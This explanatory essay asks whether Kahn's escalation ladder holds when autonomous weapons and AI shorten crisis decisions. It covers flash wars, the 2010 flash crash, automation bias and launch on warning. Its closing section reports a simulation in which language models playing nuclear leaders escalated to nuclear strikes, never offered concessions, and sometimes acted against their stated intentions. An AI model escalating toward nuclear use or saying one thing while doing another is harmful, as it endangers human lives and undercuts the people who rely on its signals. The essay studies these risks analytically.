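# Does the Escalation Ladder Survive Machine Speed? Flash Wars and Compressed Crisis Decisions

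## What does Kahn's escalation ladder assume about how leaders decide?

The American strategist Herman Kahn published the escalation ladder in 1965. It describes conflict between nuclear powers as a series of steps from a diplomatic dispute to all-out nuclear war. In his account, leaders choose whether to move up or down. Armed forces now delegate parts of detection, decision and attack to software that works faster than people can deliberate, which raises the question of whether Kahn's account still holds.

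Kahn began as a physicist and worked on weapons design at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the US Air Force. According to a 2023 article in the British magazine Prospect, he wrote about escalation in his first book, *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), as though leaders would probably lose control of it. The United States and the Soviet Union then survived the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least in its early stages. Kahn set out what those steps might be in *On Escalation* (1965).

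### Rungs, groups and thresholds

The ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups. Six thresholds, or firebreaks, separate the groups, and the parties treat each one as marking a difference in kind. The table gives one rung from each group, following the text in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. A "central" war is one that the superpowers fight against each other's homelands, an "exemplary" attack sends a message, and "counterforce" strikes hit weapons and bases rather than cities.

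| Group | Rungs | One rung from the group | Threshold above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Solemn and formal declarations (3) | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force (5) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war, exemplary (21) | Central sanctuary (no attacks on the homelands) |
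| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the enemy's interior (26) | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Slow-motion counterforce war (34) | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

In a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), Kahn argued that once a war had begun, no other boundary was as easy to define and understand as the one against using nuclear weapons. He thought two or three uses would weaken that boundary, and he expected uncontrolled escalation to follow a second or third use more readily than the first.

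Kahn places "Barely nuclear war" (rung 15) below the threshold of no nuclear use, even though in it a weapon goes off without authority or one side pretends that it did. He reasoned that the other side would presumably accept this as an accident or a limited episode, and the rung's placement depends heavily on that assumption.

### How a leader was meant to use it

Kahn assumes that a leader picks a step, watches the reply, and then climbs, holds or steps down. He called this a "competition in risk-taking". Either side could usually win by increasing its effort if the other did not match the increase. In his view, leaders hold back mostly because they fear the reply, including an overreaction, and much less because of the burden of the step itself. According to the publisher's summary of *On Escalation*, leaders must decide at each rung before escalation continues, and "the options are always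 there".

Before the war in Ukraine, Russia massed troops on the border, which Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) matches to rungs 5 and 6, a show of force and a significant mobilisation. Ukraine put off general mobilisation and breaking diplomatic relations (rung 10) until the day of the invasion, probably because it did not want to give Moscow a pretext. The ladder worked as Kahn described only on Ukraine's side, where leaders judged the likely reply to the next rung and held back.

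Strategists also used the ladder to describe advantage. A side has escalation dominance when it has what Kahn called "marked advantages in a given region of the escalation ladder". If one country is winning a conventional war and would also come out ahead if the fighting turned nuclear, its opponent can accept defeat in the conventional war or climb to a rung where it does worse. The historian Lawrence Freedman told Prospect that dominance puts the burden of that decision on the weaker side, and the danger to both is that the weaker side gambles on escalating.

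In practice, few states achieve escalation dominance. Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND argued in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force, that even a much weaker enemy can usually find some way to escalate, and that dominance coerces only an enemy who knows about it. They thought NATO came close to dominance during its 1999 air campaign against Serbia, as the Serbian leadership eventually recognised.

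### What Kahn conceded

Kahn did not believe that crises climb one rung at a time. He called the ladder a metaphor and a "scenario generator", a device for imagining how a dispute might develop, and wrote that it contained many paths, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". He also spent a whole chapter of his book on the metaphor's defects. The political scientist Graham Allison reports in *Destined for War* (2017) that Kahn thought two powers would rarely climb the ladder methodically, and that background conditions could make them skip rungs.

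Kahn also compared escalation to taking a lift in a department store with seven floors, each with its own range of options. This comparison shifts attention from individual rungs to the thresholds between floors. A side that flies more air sorties in an existing war stays on the same floor, but it changes floors if it starts bombing a neutral country's supply depots.

Kahn also allowed for a sudden leap to all-out war that skips the rungs between. He called this "eruption" and wrote that it could be deliberate or inadvertent. Krepon (2009), in *Herman Kahn*, lists the eight factors by which Kahn measured the degree of escalation. "Likelihood of eruption" comes second, after apparent closeness to all-out war and ahead of provocation, broken precedents and damage done. So an act can rank high on the ladder partly because it makes eruption more likely, even if it destroys very little.

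Kahn also warned that to rely even on slow, rung-by-rung escalation "is a dangerous strategy", a line quoted in a hostile review in The New York Review of Books in July 1965. He argued in his defence that states would escalate anyway and should know the risks.

Critics who attack a strictly sequential ladder are therefore attacking a simplification, though an influential one. A commentary from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, grants that many people have dismissed the false precision of the 44 rungs, but argues that the orderly, almost predictable process they suggest still underlies many ideas about deterrence. Freedman similarly objects that the ladder can be "dangerously misleading" without Kahn's explanations. Strategists also continue to design new ladders. The NATO Defense College describes a ten-rung version that Andrei Kokoshin, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council,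 published in 2018.

Kahn's caveats do not answer some deeper objections. *Reconstructing the Ladder* (Lo, Ng and Lo, 2022) points out that he never explained how rungs appear or disappear. States can create them, as India in effect did when it developed a doctrine of small, quick strikes into Pakistan so that it could answer militant attacks without a full-scale war. Pakistan then tested a short-range nuclear missile, which many observers saw as an attempt to place a nuclear rung low enough to block the Indian one. A new weapon can therefore change the ladder itself, as well as a state's position on it, while a rival is still working from the old version.

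Krepon objects that the Cold War literature on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which might be rare once someone had used a nuclear weapon. The literature also presumed that Soviet commanders would respect the ladder's rungs, which he writes turned out to be badly mistaken.

### Schelling's slope

The economist Thomas Schelling, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND, had already offered a different image in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Prospect compares with the ladder. He imagined two adversaries roped together on a curved slope above a chasm. The further down they go, the steeper the ground and the greater the chance of slipping, but nobody knows exactly how great the chance is or how much the next step adds to it. One can put pressure on the other by moving to where both might fall, and the other may back off rather than risk it. Schelling called this the "threat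 that leaves something to chance", in which a leader deliberately creates a risk of war that the leader "does not completely control".

On Kahn's ladder, the pressure comes mainly from the next step, which a leader can take or withhold, while on Schelling's slope it comes from the risk of an accident that neither side would choose. Faulty communications, panic and false alarms therefore become part of the bargaining. The two men's views were closer than their metaphors, since Kahn also wrote of competing in risk and admitted that a player "may be unlucky and lose the gamble". But Schelling's account assumes less control. It allows for some malfunction, and even depends on the possibility of it. It also requires a danger that both sides can see and enough time for one of them to retreat before the accident happens.

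### Three ways to cross a threshold

Morgan, Mueller and colleagues objected to the ladder metaphor because "you cannot fall up a ladder." Climbing takes effort, they argued, whereas states often escalate without meaning to. They classified escalation by how it comes about.

Deliberate escalation fits the ladder best. In the First World War, for example, Germany's leaders began unrestricted submarine warfare because they hoped to strangle the British economy. They knew they were crossing a line and judged the gamble worthwhile. They were wrong, since the policy helped bring the United States into the war.

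Inadvertent escalation happens when a state deliberately does something that it thinks is minor but the other side thinks is serious. When United Nations forces drove into North Korea in 1950, Washington considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to signal that it would fight, but too subtly, and it entered the war without realising that the Americans had missed the message.

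Accidental escalation starts with an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against British cities.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and RAND warns that they can interfere with each other. Threats may deter a deliberate step, but they don't stop the other side from crossing a threshold it cannot see, and the forces that make a threat convincing may also make an accident more likely. One episode can also involve more than one kind of escalation, as when the mistaken bombing of London was followed by a deliberate raid on Berlin.

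According to Rosenblatt's *On War and Violence, Real and Abstract*, a 1965 review in Harvard's student newspaper, Kahn ranked an accident during a very tense crisis as the most likely way for a nuclear war to begin, ahead of an American or Soviet strike. But according to the publisher's summary of *On Escalation*, he also said that annihilation is unlikely to come through accident. The two views are compatible if leaders can regain control after the first mistake, and most of what Kahn wrote about the middle of the ladder assumes that they can.

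### Four conditions

Leaders could use the ladder in this way only if the following four conditions held. They are an inference from how the ladder works, not Kahn's own list.

Kahn's ladder assumes that leaders have time between steps to see the other side's reply, work out what it means and decide how to respond. Some of his rungs allow plenty of time. At rung 17, governments move about a fifth of their people out of the cities, and he imagined a slow-motion counterforce war in which each side hunts the other's submarines and missiles for weeks or months. But he also thought that a thermonuclear war might be over in a few hours, so time was already short near the top of the ladder in 1965. A "flash war", the defence analyst Paul Scharre's term for a conflict that automated systems start or widen before people can intervene, would remove the time to decide on lower rungs too.

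The ladder assumes that leaders control their own forces. Each step is supposed to convey a leader's intention, but an adversary who sees a missile launch cannot easily tell whether anyone ordered it. Kahn expected nuclear powers to be "extraordinarily cautious" after a first exchange and not to escalate automatically, provided that most or all of them had reliable command and control and understood the tactics of a controlled response.

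Kahn's ladder assumes that both sides recognise the same thresholds. The Pentagon official Alain Enthoven described the nuclear firebreak as a distinction that both combatants could recognise and agree on "if they want to". Lesser thresholds are harder to recognise. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in Bosnia for purely practical reasons, and Serbian leaders took it as a major escalation. Kahn saw this difficulty and drew up a Soviet ladder that differed from his American one, but he could not guarantee that an opponent thought in rungs at all. By late 1965 Rosenblatt had observed that American forces had raised the violence in Vietnam by careful degrees, while the Vietcong were apparently using no such scheme.

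Kahn's ladder assumes that leaders have a way to stop or step down. Kahn wrote that one aggressive side is enough to start a quarrel, but "it usually does take two to make an agreement". Restraint alone does not show why a side is holding back. His example was Hitler, who avoided provoking the British after the fall of France in the hope of weakening their will to fight on. A leader who wants out of a crisis therefore needs a way to tell the other side and be believed. Wohlstetter reprints Kahn's account of asking audiences what President Johnson would do if a Soviet strike had obliterated New York. By 1965 the overwhelming majority said that Johnson should get on the hot line to Moscow. Kahn thought that five years earlier most would have chosen a large or all-out reply without communicating further with the Soviets.

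## Could machines escalate a war before people can stop it?

A hot line helps leaders stop a fight only if they learn of it in time, and Paul Scharre thinks automated forces could deprive them of that chance. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human action once activated. He discussed the danger of a flash war in his book *Army of None* (2018) and later in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

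### How a flash war would start

The process begins with peacetime competition. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and make worse but faster decisions. A force with good judgement might lose to one with poor judgement that always fires first. Armed forces could therefore install software they don't fully trust, because they expect a rival to do the same.

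*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) reports that in March 2016 Work said the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

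Rival military systems may meet for the first time in a crisis. Each side has tested its software against its own guesses about the enemy, because it has no access to the enemy's code. Scharre's example is American and Chinese drones operating close together in the South China Sea or the Taiwan Strait. A drone boat might collide with another vessel, or an automated defence might shoot something down. The other side's systems would respond as programmed, and the first side's systems would respond to that, even though every step may follow a rule that looked sensible when it was written.

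People find out late what the machines have done. Scharre compares the commander in a machine-speed fight to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general instructions but can't intervene in the play. Political leaders are even further away, and they also have to work out whether the other government meant any of it. The opening incident may be accidental escalation in the usual sense, but the automated replies are harder to classify because somebody authorised the rule behind them, though probably without imagining this use of it.

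### The crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre takes the idea from financial markets, where trading programs act in milliseconds. On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff at two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its timeline in *The Flash Crash* (2010) and add their own analysis of the trading records.

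At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect shares it already held. Its program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In a calm market, high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But that afternoon, volume rose partly because fast trading firms were passing contracts back and forth, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

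Within 13 minutes the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-Mini had fallen 5.1%. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

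Some individual shares and funds kept falling after the pause. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2.40. Most securities were back at realistic prices by 3.08.

According to Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders made the 2010 crash worse by taking the last available contracts at each price ahead of slower traders, but they did not cause it. The trigger was an ordinary business decision, which the company carried out with a badly chosen rule, and nothing had to malfunction. A flash war could likewise start with a routine deployment, even if every weapon worked properly.

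The analogy holds for how harm builds up. Rivals keep their programs secret and each program reacts to what the others do, so together they can produce a result nobody chose. The analogy fails for how the market recovered. The exchange could pause all E-Mini trading without the traders' consent, and its owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with giving participants time to enter, change or cancel orders. Exchanges also cancelled many of the most distorted trades afterwards. As Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), battlefields have no such fail-safes, and no authority can undo the sinking of a ship.

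Another, less obvious difference is that when a market falls too far, cheap shares give people a reason to buy and push prices back up, whereas a damaged airbase gives its owner a reason to retaliate.

### Speed and the response rule

The speed of an exchange of attacks is separate from how much each side escalates. Suppose, for illustration, that each side answers every attack with 1.1 times the force it has just received. Force then doubles about every seven exchanges and reaches roughly 300 times the original after 60 exchanges (1.1 multiplied by itself 60 times). This takes a minute at one exchange a second, but 60 hours at one exchange an hour, which gives two governments time to notice and talk.

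Now suppose that each side answers with 0.9 times the force it received. After 60 exchanges, only about 0.2% of the original force remains, and the fighting dies out at either pace. Whether the fighting escalates depends on how much force each side returns, and speed affects only how soon that happens.

The dividing line between escalating and dying down is a reply of exactly equal force, which is uncomfortably close to what many people would call proportionate. If sensors overestimate each attack by a tenth, a system ordered to match attacks exactly will reply with 1.1 times the force of each one.

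Leaders may also choose a dangerous rule on purpose. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which governments show toughness during negotiations by tightening their defence policies and programming them directly into drone fleets. One border violation then triggers an automatic response that crosses a more serious boundary, and the responses escalate to global war. The scenario is speculative, but its first step is plausible because a harsh automatic response is an effective threat until someone tests it.

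Real commanders adjust their responses rather than applying a constant multiplier. Scharre points out that a person can follow a vague order, such as to use force in self-defence but not start a war. Such an order lets an officer hold back when the fifth exchange looks worse than the first. Scharre isn't sure that AI systems would understand the consequences as people do, and he thinks that adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban missile crisis would have made it more brittle.

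### Evidence from real weapons

Armed forces have used automatic weapons for decades in a narrow role, defending against aircraft and missiles. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre said that at least 30 countries had such systems, which include the American Patriot and Aegis. People normally decide when to fire, but they can switch the systems to an automatic mode if too many missiles arrive at once.

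During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The incidents show that a highly automated defence can lead its own side into a fatal mistake before anyone corrects it. They are weak evidence for a flash war, though, because the aircraft were friendly. Unlike rivals in a crisis, London and Washington had no reason to suspect each other of an attack, and each could ask the other what had happened.

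*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports a more recent case from Ukraine. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones beyond their operators' control attacked Zaporizhzhia, using AI software to find fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and killed three civilians who were running for shelter. Moffett calls it the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians. The attack shows that such weapons are already in use and can make fatal errors. But the drones were attacking a fixed type of target, and no automated Ukrainian system was responding to them in a feedback loop.

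### A wargame with thinking machines

With no real flash war to study, researchers have turned to wargames. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to equally fast escalation.

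RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems in its wargame led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The team had speculated beforehand that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Instead, the fighting grew until it killed people, and Wong recalled that "it was a different game after that." The first human deaths seem to have been a threshold, which the players reached through the actions of machines.

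The players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. This resembles Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, because a government that gives its weapons more autonomy accepts a greater risk of a clash it did not order. Outside a game, a rival can't easily see a software setting, so it may miss the signal or disbelieve a government that announces the setting. RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If one side de-escalated, the other side's software might therefore carry on as before.

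RAND calls the study exploratory, and one game cannot show how often such escalation would happen. The game's weapons were imaginary, so their behaviour depended on what designers and players assumed they would do. The game also can't isolate the effect of speed, because no second group played the same crisis with slower systems. By contrast, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations run as a randomised trial, in which players with at least ten years' experience in national security received different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI.

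A single game can still reveal a path that planners had overlooked. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that the value of a game played once or twice lies partly in how the players reach their decisions. By that standard, RAND's most useful finding may be the use of autonomy settings as signals, because this is a new move that governments could make and misread.

### Why physical war is slower

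Scharre himself accepts that software does not make missiles fly faster. He says missiles might take 20 minutes to arrive and a full exchange of salvos might last several hours, while even a rapid ground invasion would take days. He thinks large-scale war in which humans do not control tactics could be 30 or 40 years away.

Limited weapon stocks also restrain escalation. In the illustrative calculation, five minutes at one exchange a second would multiply the original force more than two trillion times, so both sides would run out of weapons long before that. Scarcity also makes officers reluctant to let expensive weapons choose their own targets. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship missile that could search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but retired it in the 1990s. Navy people told Scharre that a ship carried only a few of these missiles and could not recover one that found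 nothing. Cheap or reusable drones weaken this restraint, as does software that lets one person launch a hundred of them, though people must still build the drones and bring them to the front.

Commanders also want control of their forces. Senior American officers say people should stay "in the loop", even though official policy doesn't require it, and Scharre hears similar views from Chinese officers, who worry about errors and prefer control from the top. Altmann and Sauer note that this caution is partly selfish, because fully autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. The race that Work feared has also been slower than the word suggests. Scharre cites a Bloomberg estimate that AI received about 1% of the US defence budget, and he thinks the American military is at least five years behind the best available AI.

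He adds that there are no real historical examples of accidental wars. A collision between drones would probably not cause a full-scale war unless leaders were already looking for an excuse.

These are good reasons to doubt that a major war could begin and end in minutes, but weaker reasons to doubt that a fast exchange could set off a slow war. Scharre expects automation to advance much sooner in cyberspace, where Russian attacks have disabled some Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds. Cyber and electronic warfare are also where Work was ready to delegate authority, so people may give up control first where events move fastest. Local drone battles could be next, because the distances are short.

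Suppose such an exchange lasts two minutes and leaves a naval base without communications and a destroyer on fire. The leaders then have hours or days to decide what to do, as Kahn assumed, but they start from a position neither of them chose. Sailors are dead, and the public may demand revenge. Scharre has a similar concern about a crisis like Cuba. An automated shootdown could make it harder for leaders to back down, though it would not force them into war.

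### Brakes that a rival might accept

In *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose a military circuit breaker like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Governments would agree by treaty on a measure of escalation, which might combine the growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too quickly, all autonomous weapons and AI decision aids would pause or scale back their attacks. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

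The proposal has no central authority, like a stock exchange, to impose the pause. Each government would have to install the breaker in its own weapons and trust its enemy to do the same, and whichever side ignored the pause would gain an advantage. The three men admit that an aggressor might stay just below the trigger while taking what it wanted. It might also set off the pause deliberately, just after seizing an island and before the defender could respond. They accept that defenders may suffer short-term tactical defeats and consider this better than a wider war, though a government whose territory is at stake may well disagree.

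Limits on autonomy would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but Scharre notes that these limits are "embedded in your software and your operations". A state that opened its code to inspection would show its rival how to defeat its systems. A pause is also useful only if people act during it. If both sides' systems restart with the same response rule, the escalation resumes where it left off.

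A government can sometimes restrain escalation without trusting its rival. In the illustrative calculation, if one side keeps answering with 1.1 times the force it receives and the other answers with 0.8 times, each pair of replies reduces the force to 0.88 of its previous level, and the exchange dies out. One careful government could therefore stop this spiral alone, for instance by capping what its systems may do before a person approves more, though it would absorb more force than it returned. Scharre makes a related argument about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. If a policy is wise whatever others do, a state can adopt it without proof that they have done the same.

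Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, and Scharre have proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for US and Soviet warships and military aircraft operating near each other. The new agreement would set rules for autonomous craft and give governments a way to discuss incidents. Existing rules fit such craft badly. Tom Shugart, a retired US submarine commander who ran a wargame on the problem, told Breaking Defense that some agreements require precautions such as a permanent lookout, which a vessel without a crew can't provide. He said others cover only crewed ships and aircraft.

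China once seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, then returned it and said someone junior had acted without authorisation. Because the drone could not resist, both governments could treat the seizure as a mistake. A robotic warship programmed to defend itself might have fired on the boarding party. Governments could agree beforehand how close a crew may come to such a ship and what warning the ship must give.

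Rivals could check compliance with these rules more easily than a promise about code, because they can watch how a vessel behaves at sea. But months of good conduct would be weak evidence of how the vessel would behave in a crisis, since a government can change the vessel's settings without outsiders noticing.

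## What does a shortage of time do to decisions in a nuclear crisis?

In Scharre's account, leaders usually have hours or days to respond after a fast clash. Michael Horowitz argued in a 2019 article on autonomous weapons that leaders may give up some of that time in advance because they expect the next war to be too fast for them. In the abstract for *When Speed Kills*, a University of Oxford talk that June, he singled out the weapons' ability to operate faster and people's reduced control over them. Both could weaken crisis stability, the condition in which neither side feels pressed to strike first.

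### How the expectation of speed does harm

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that if machines speed up conventional war, a country can lose one faster. Its leaders may worry that the enemy will kill them or cripple their forces before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. One precaution is launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear weapons after sensors detect an incoming attack but before it lands. Another is pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders or a machine advance authority to fire.

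These policies help preserve leaders' ability to retaliate, but they make mistaken retaliation more likely. Launch on warning leaves only minutes to check whether an attack is real. Pre-delegation gives the decision to people who may know little about the wider crisis. Leaders can adopt either policy long before any fighting because of what they expect the enemy's machines to do, so the danger can arise even if those machines don't work.

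The Soviet Union developed a form of pre-delegation called Perimeter. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack, it would try to contact the General Staff, and if nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. Such a system could give leaders less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, because they would know that retaliation would follow even if they were killed.

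Speed does not always favour striking first. In *Article Review 137*, Grauer (2020) summarises Horowitz's 2019 argument that fast autonomous weapons could encourage first strikes, but that leaders might hold back because they doubted their own weapons and did not know how the enemy's would respond. Grauer also describes a Cold War study by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge, who found that new technologies by themselves rarely gave states a reason to escalate a war, and more often accelerated pressures that came from politics or military plans.

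### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, showed an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Other people would still have had to order a launch, but they would have had to decide quickly, based on a false report.

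Petrov avoided automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for errors. In experiments cited by Horowitz, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some people a very reliable but imperfect automated aid for a monitoring task. Those people did worse than people without the aid, because they missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when their training and other, fully accurate indicators contradicted it. Horowitz sees the same bias in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, when crews trusted a system that had misidentified friendly aircraft.

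Time pressure makes the bias harder to resist because people rely more on rapid intuition, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguishes from slower, deliberate reasoning. Engineers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks, because there is no large record of real ones, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. If commanders trusted the system completely, they might also cut the number of watch officers, leaving nobody to judge an alarm false, as Petrov did.

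An alarm is hardest to doubt during a crisis, because a real attack is more likely then. Suppose a system detects every real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is only about 1% likely to be real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm is about 91% likely to be real. An officer who dismisses it would probably be wrong, yet about one such alarm in 11 would still be false. Leaders need time to find independent evidence, and launch on warning may not leave them enough.

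### Why leaders might keep their time

Horowitz also gives reasons to think the danger is exaggerated. Software that recognises a launch sooner could give leaders more time. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and software cuts the time needed to confirm the launch from eight minutes to three, leaders gain five minutes. They benefit only if the confirmation is reliable and they spend the extra minutes thinking.

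Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, especially over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This preference may be weaker in autocracies. A ruler who distrusts the army may see an officer who can use his own judgment, as Petrov did, as a liability, and Horowitz thinks such rulers could be more willing to automate.

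He adds that nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, often under time pressure, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. This is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share the same communications, because an attack meant to win the conventional war could cut leaders off from their nuclear weapons.

Horowitz argues that the risks a state takes with AI depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its submarines will survive can wait to find out whether a warning is false, while one that expects to lose its arsenal in the first strike has much more reason to fire early. Horowitz therefore expects automation to tempt North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, more than the United States.

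AI could reduce that confidence. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow sea passages might detect submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will make a disarming strike practical soon. An attacker would have to track launchers across a large country and hit them all before they moved, and small underwater vehicles lack the power and communications to follow submarines reliably. But leaders may still adopt launch on warning because they fear, even wrongly, that a rival can find their submarines. They also need to believe that someone will survive a first strike to order retaliation, or the submarines will do little to reassure them.

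The risk may also change as people get used to the technology. Horowitz expects automation bias to be worst while a system is new and people overrate it. Disappointment or accidents may then make them trust it too little, so an officer might ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. He concedes that nobody yet has enough evidence to say whether AI will make nuclear war more likely.

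### What pledges of human control leave open

In November 2024 the US president, Joe Biden, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have made such a commitment. That includes Pakistan, although Horowitz thinks it might be tempted by automation.

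A promise of human control rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it still allows a person to order a launch on warning and AI to tell that person what is happening. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that software which only advises can still marginalise human judgement when people are short of time and cannot see how it works. They discuss the use of force in general, but a president with a few minutes to decide on a nuclear launch would be an extreme case.

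Some leaders may also want automation because it makes a threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) studied such threats in survey experiments. According to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), they found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. This fits Schelling's idea of deliberate risk, but it weakens the argument that leaders will avoid limiting their own options, since doing so can make a threat more believable. However, people answering a survey risk nothing, and a real government that believed the threat might respond by automating its own forces.

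### A simulated crisis with and without deadlines

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested what AI models do when they are running out of turns. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention.

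Payne gave the models descriptions of 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. Each option also had a number, which was hidden from the models. A return to pre-crisis positions counted as 0, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward as 175, a limited nuclear strike as 450, a threat against major cities as 850 and all-out nuclear war as 1,000. The eight options below 0 were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The numbers rank the options but do not measure damage, so averages are only a rough guide.

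Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn maximum. In the other 12 games, the models were told that the game would end after 12, 15 or 20 turns and that the side with more territory at that point would win.

| Result | 9 open-ended games | 12 games with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2: median peak action | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: games in which it reached 450 or higher | 17% | 100% |
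| GPT-5.2: average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude: average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini: average action | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2: win rate against other models | 0% | 75% |
| Claude: win rate against other models | 100% | 33% |

On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 was losing a contest over mineral deposits. Its stated reasoning was that "there is no future turn to recover", and it chose a limited nuclear strike and won. Claude and Gemini barely changed under a deadline, but they had already escalated heavily without one. GPT-5.2 was the only model that had shown much restraint, and the deadline seems to have removed it.

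The models usually moved through intermediate rungs, as a reader of Kahn might expect. Under a deadline, however, GPT-5.2 and Gemini sometimes skipped rungs. In one game, GPT-5.2 went from a major conventional operation on turn 18 to multiple tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19, a jump much like the eruption Kahn feared.

Payne reports that all three models treated first nuclear use as a distinct threshold, but elsewhere in the paper he writes that they treated tactical nuclear weapons as an extension of conventional escalation. These descriptions could both be true if the models identified the threshold but did not treat it as a strong reason to stop. At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of games. Payne counts these games as tactical nuclear use, which may overstate the number because two of the options above 450 are threats rather than strikes. The same caution applies to GPT-5.2's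 rise from 17% to 100%.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most accommodating choice they made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

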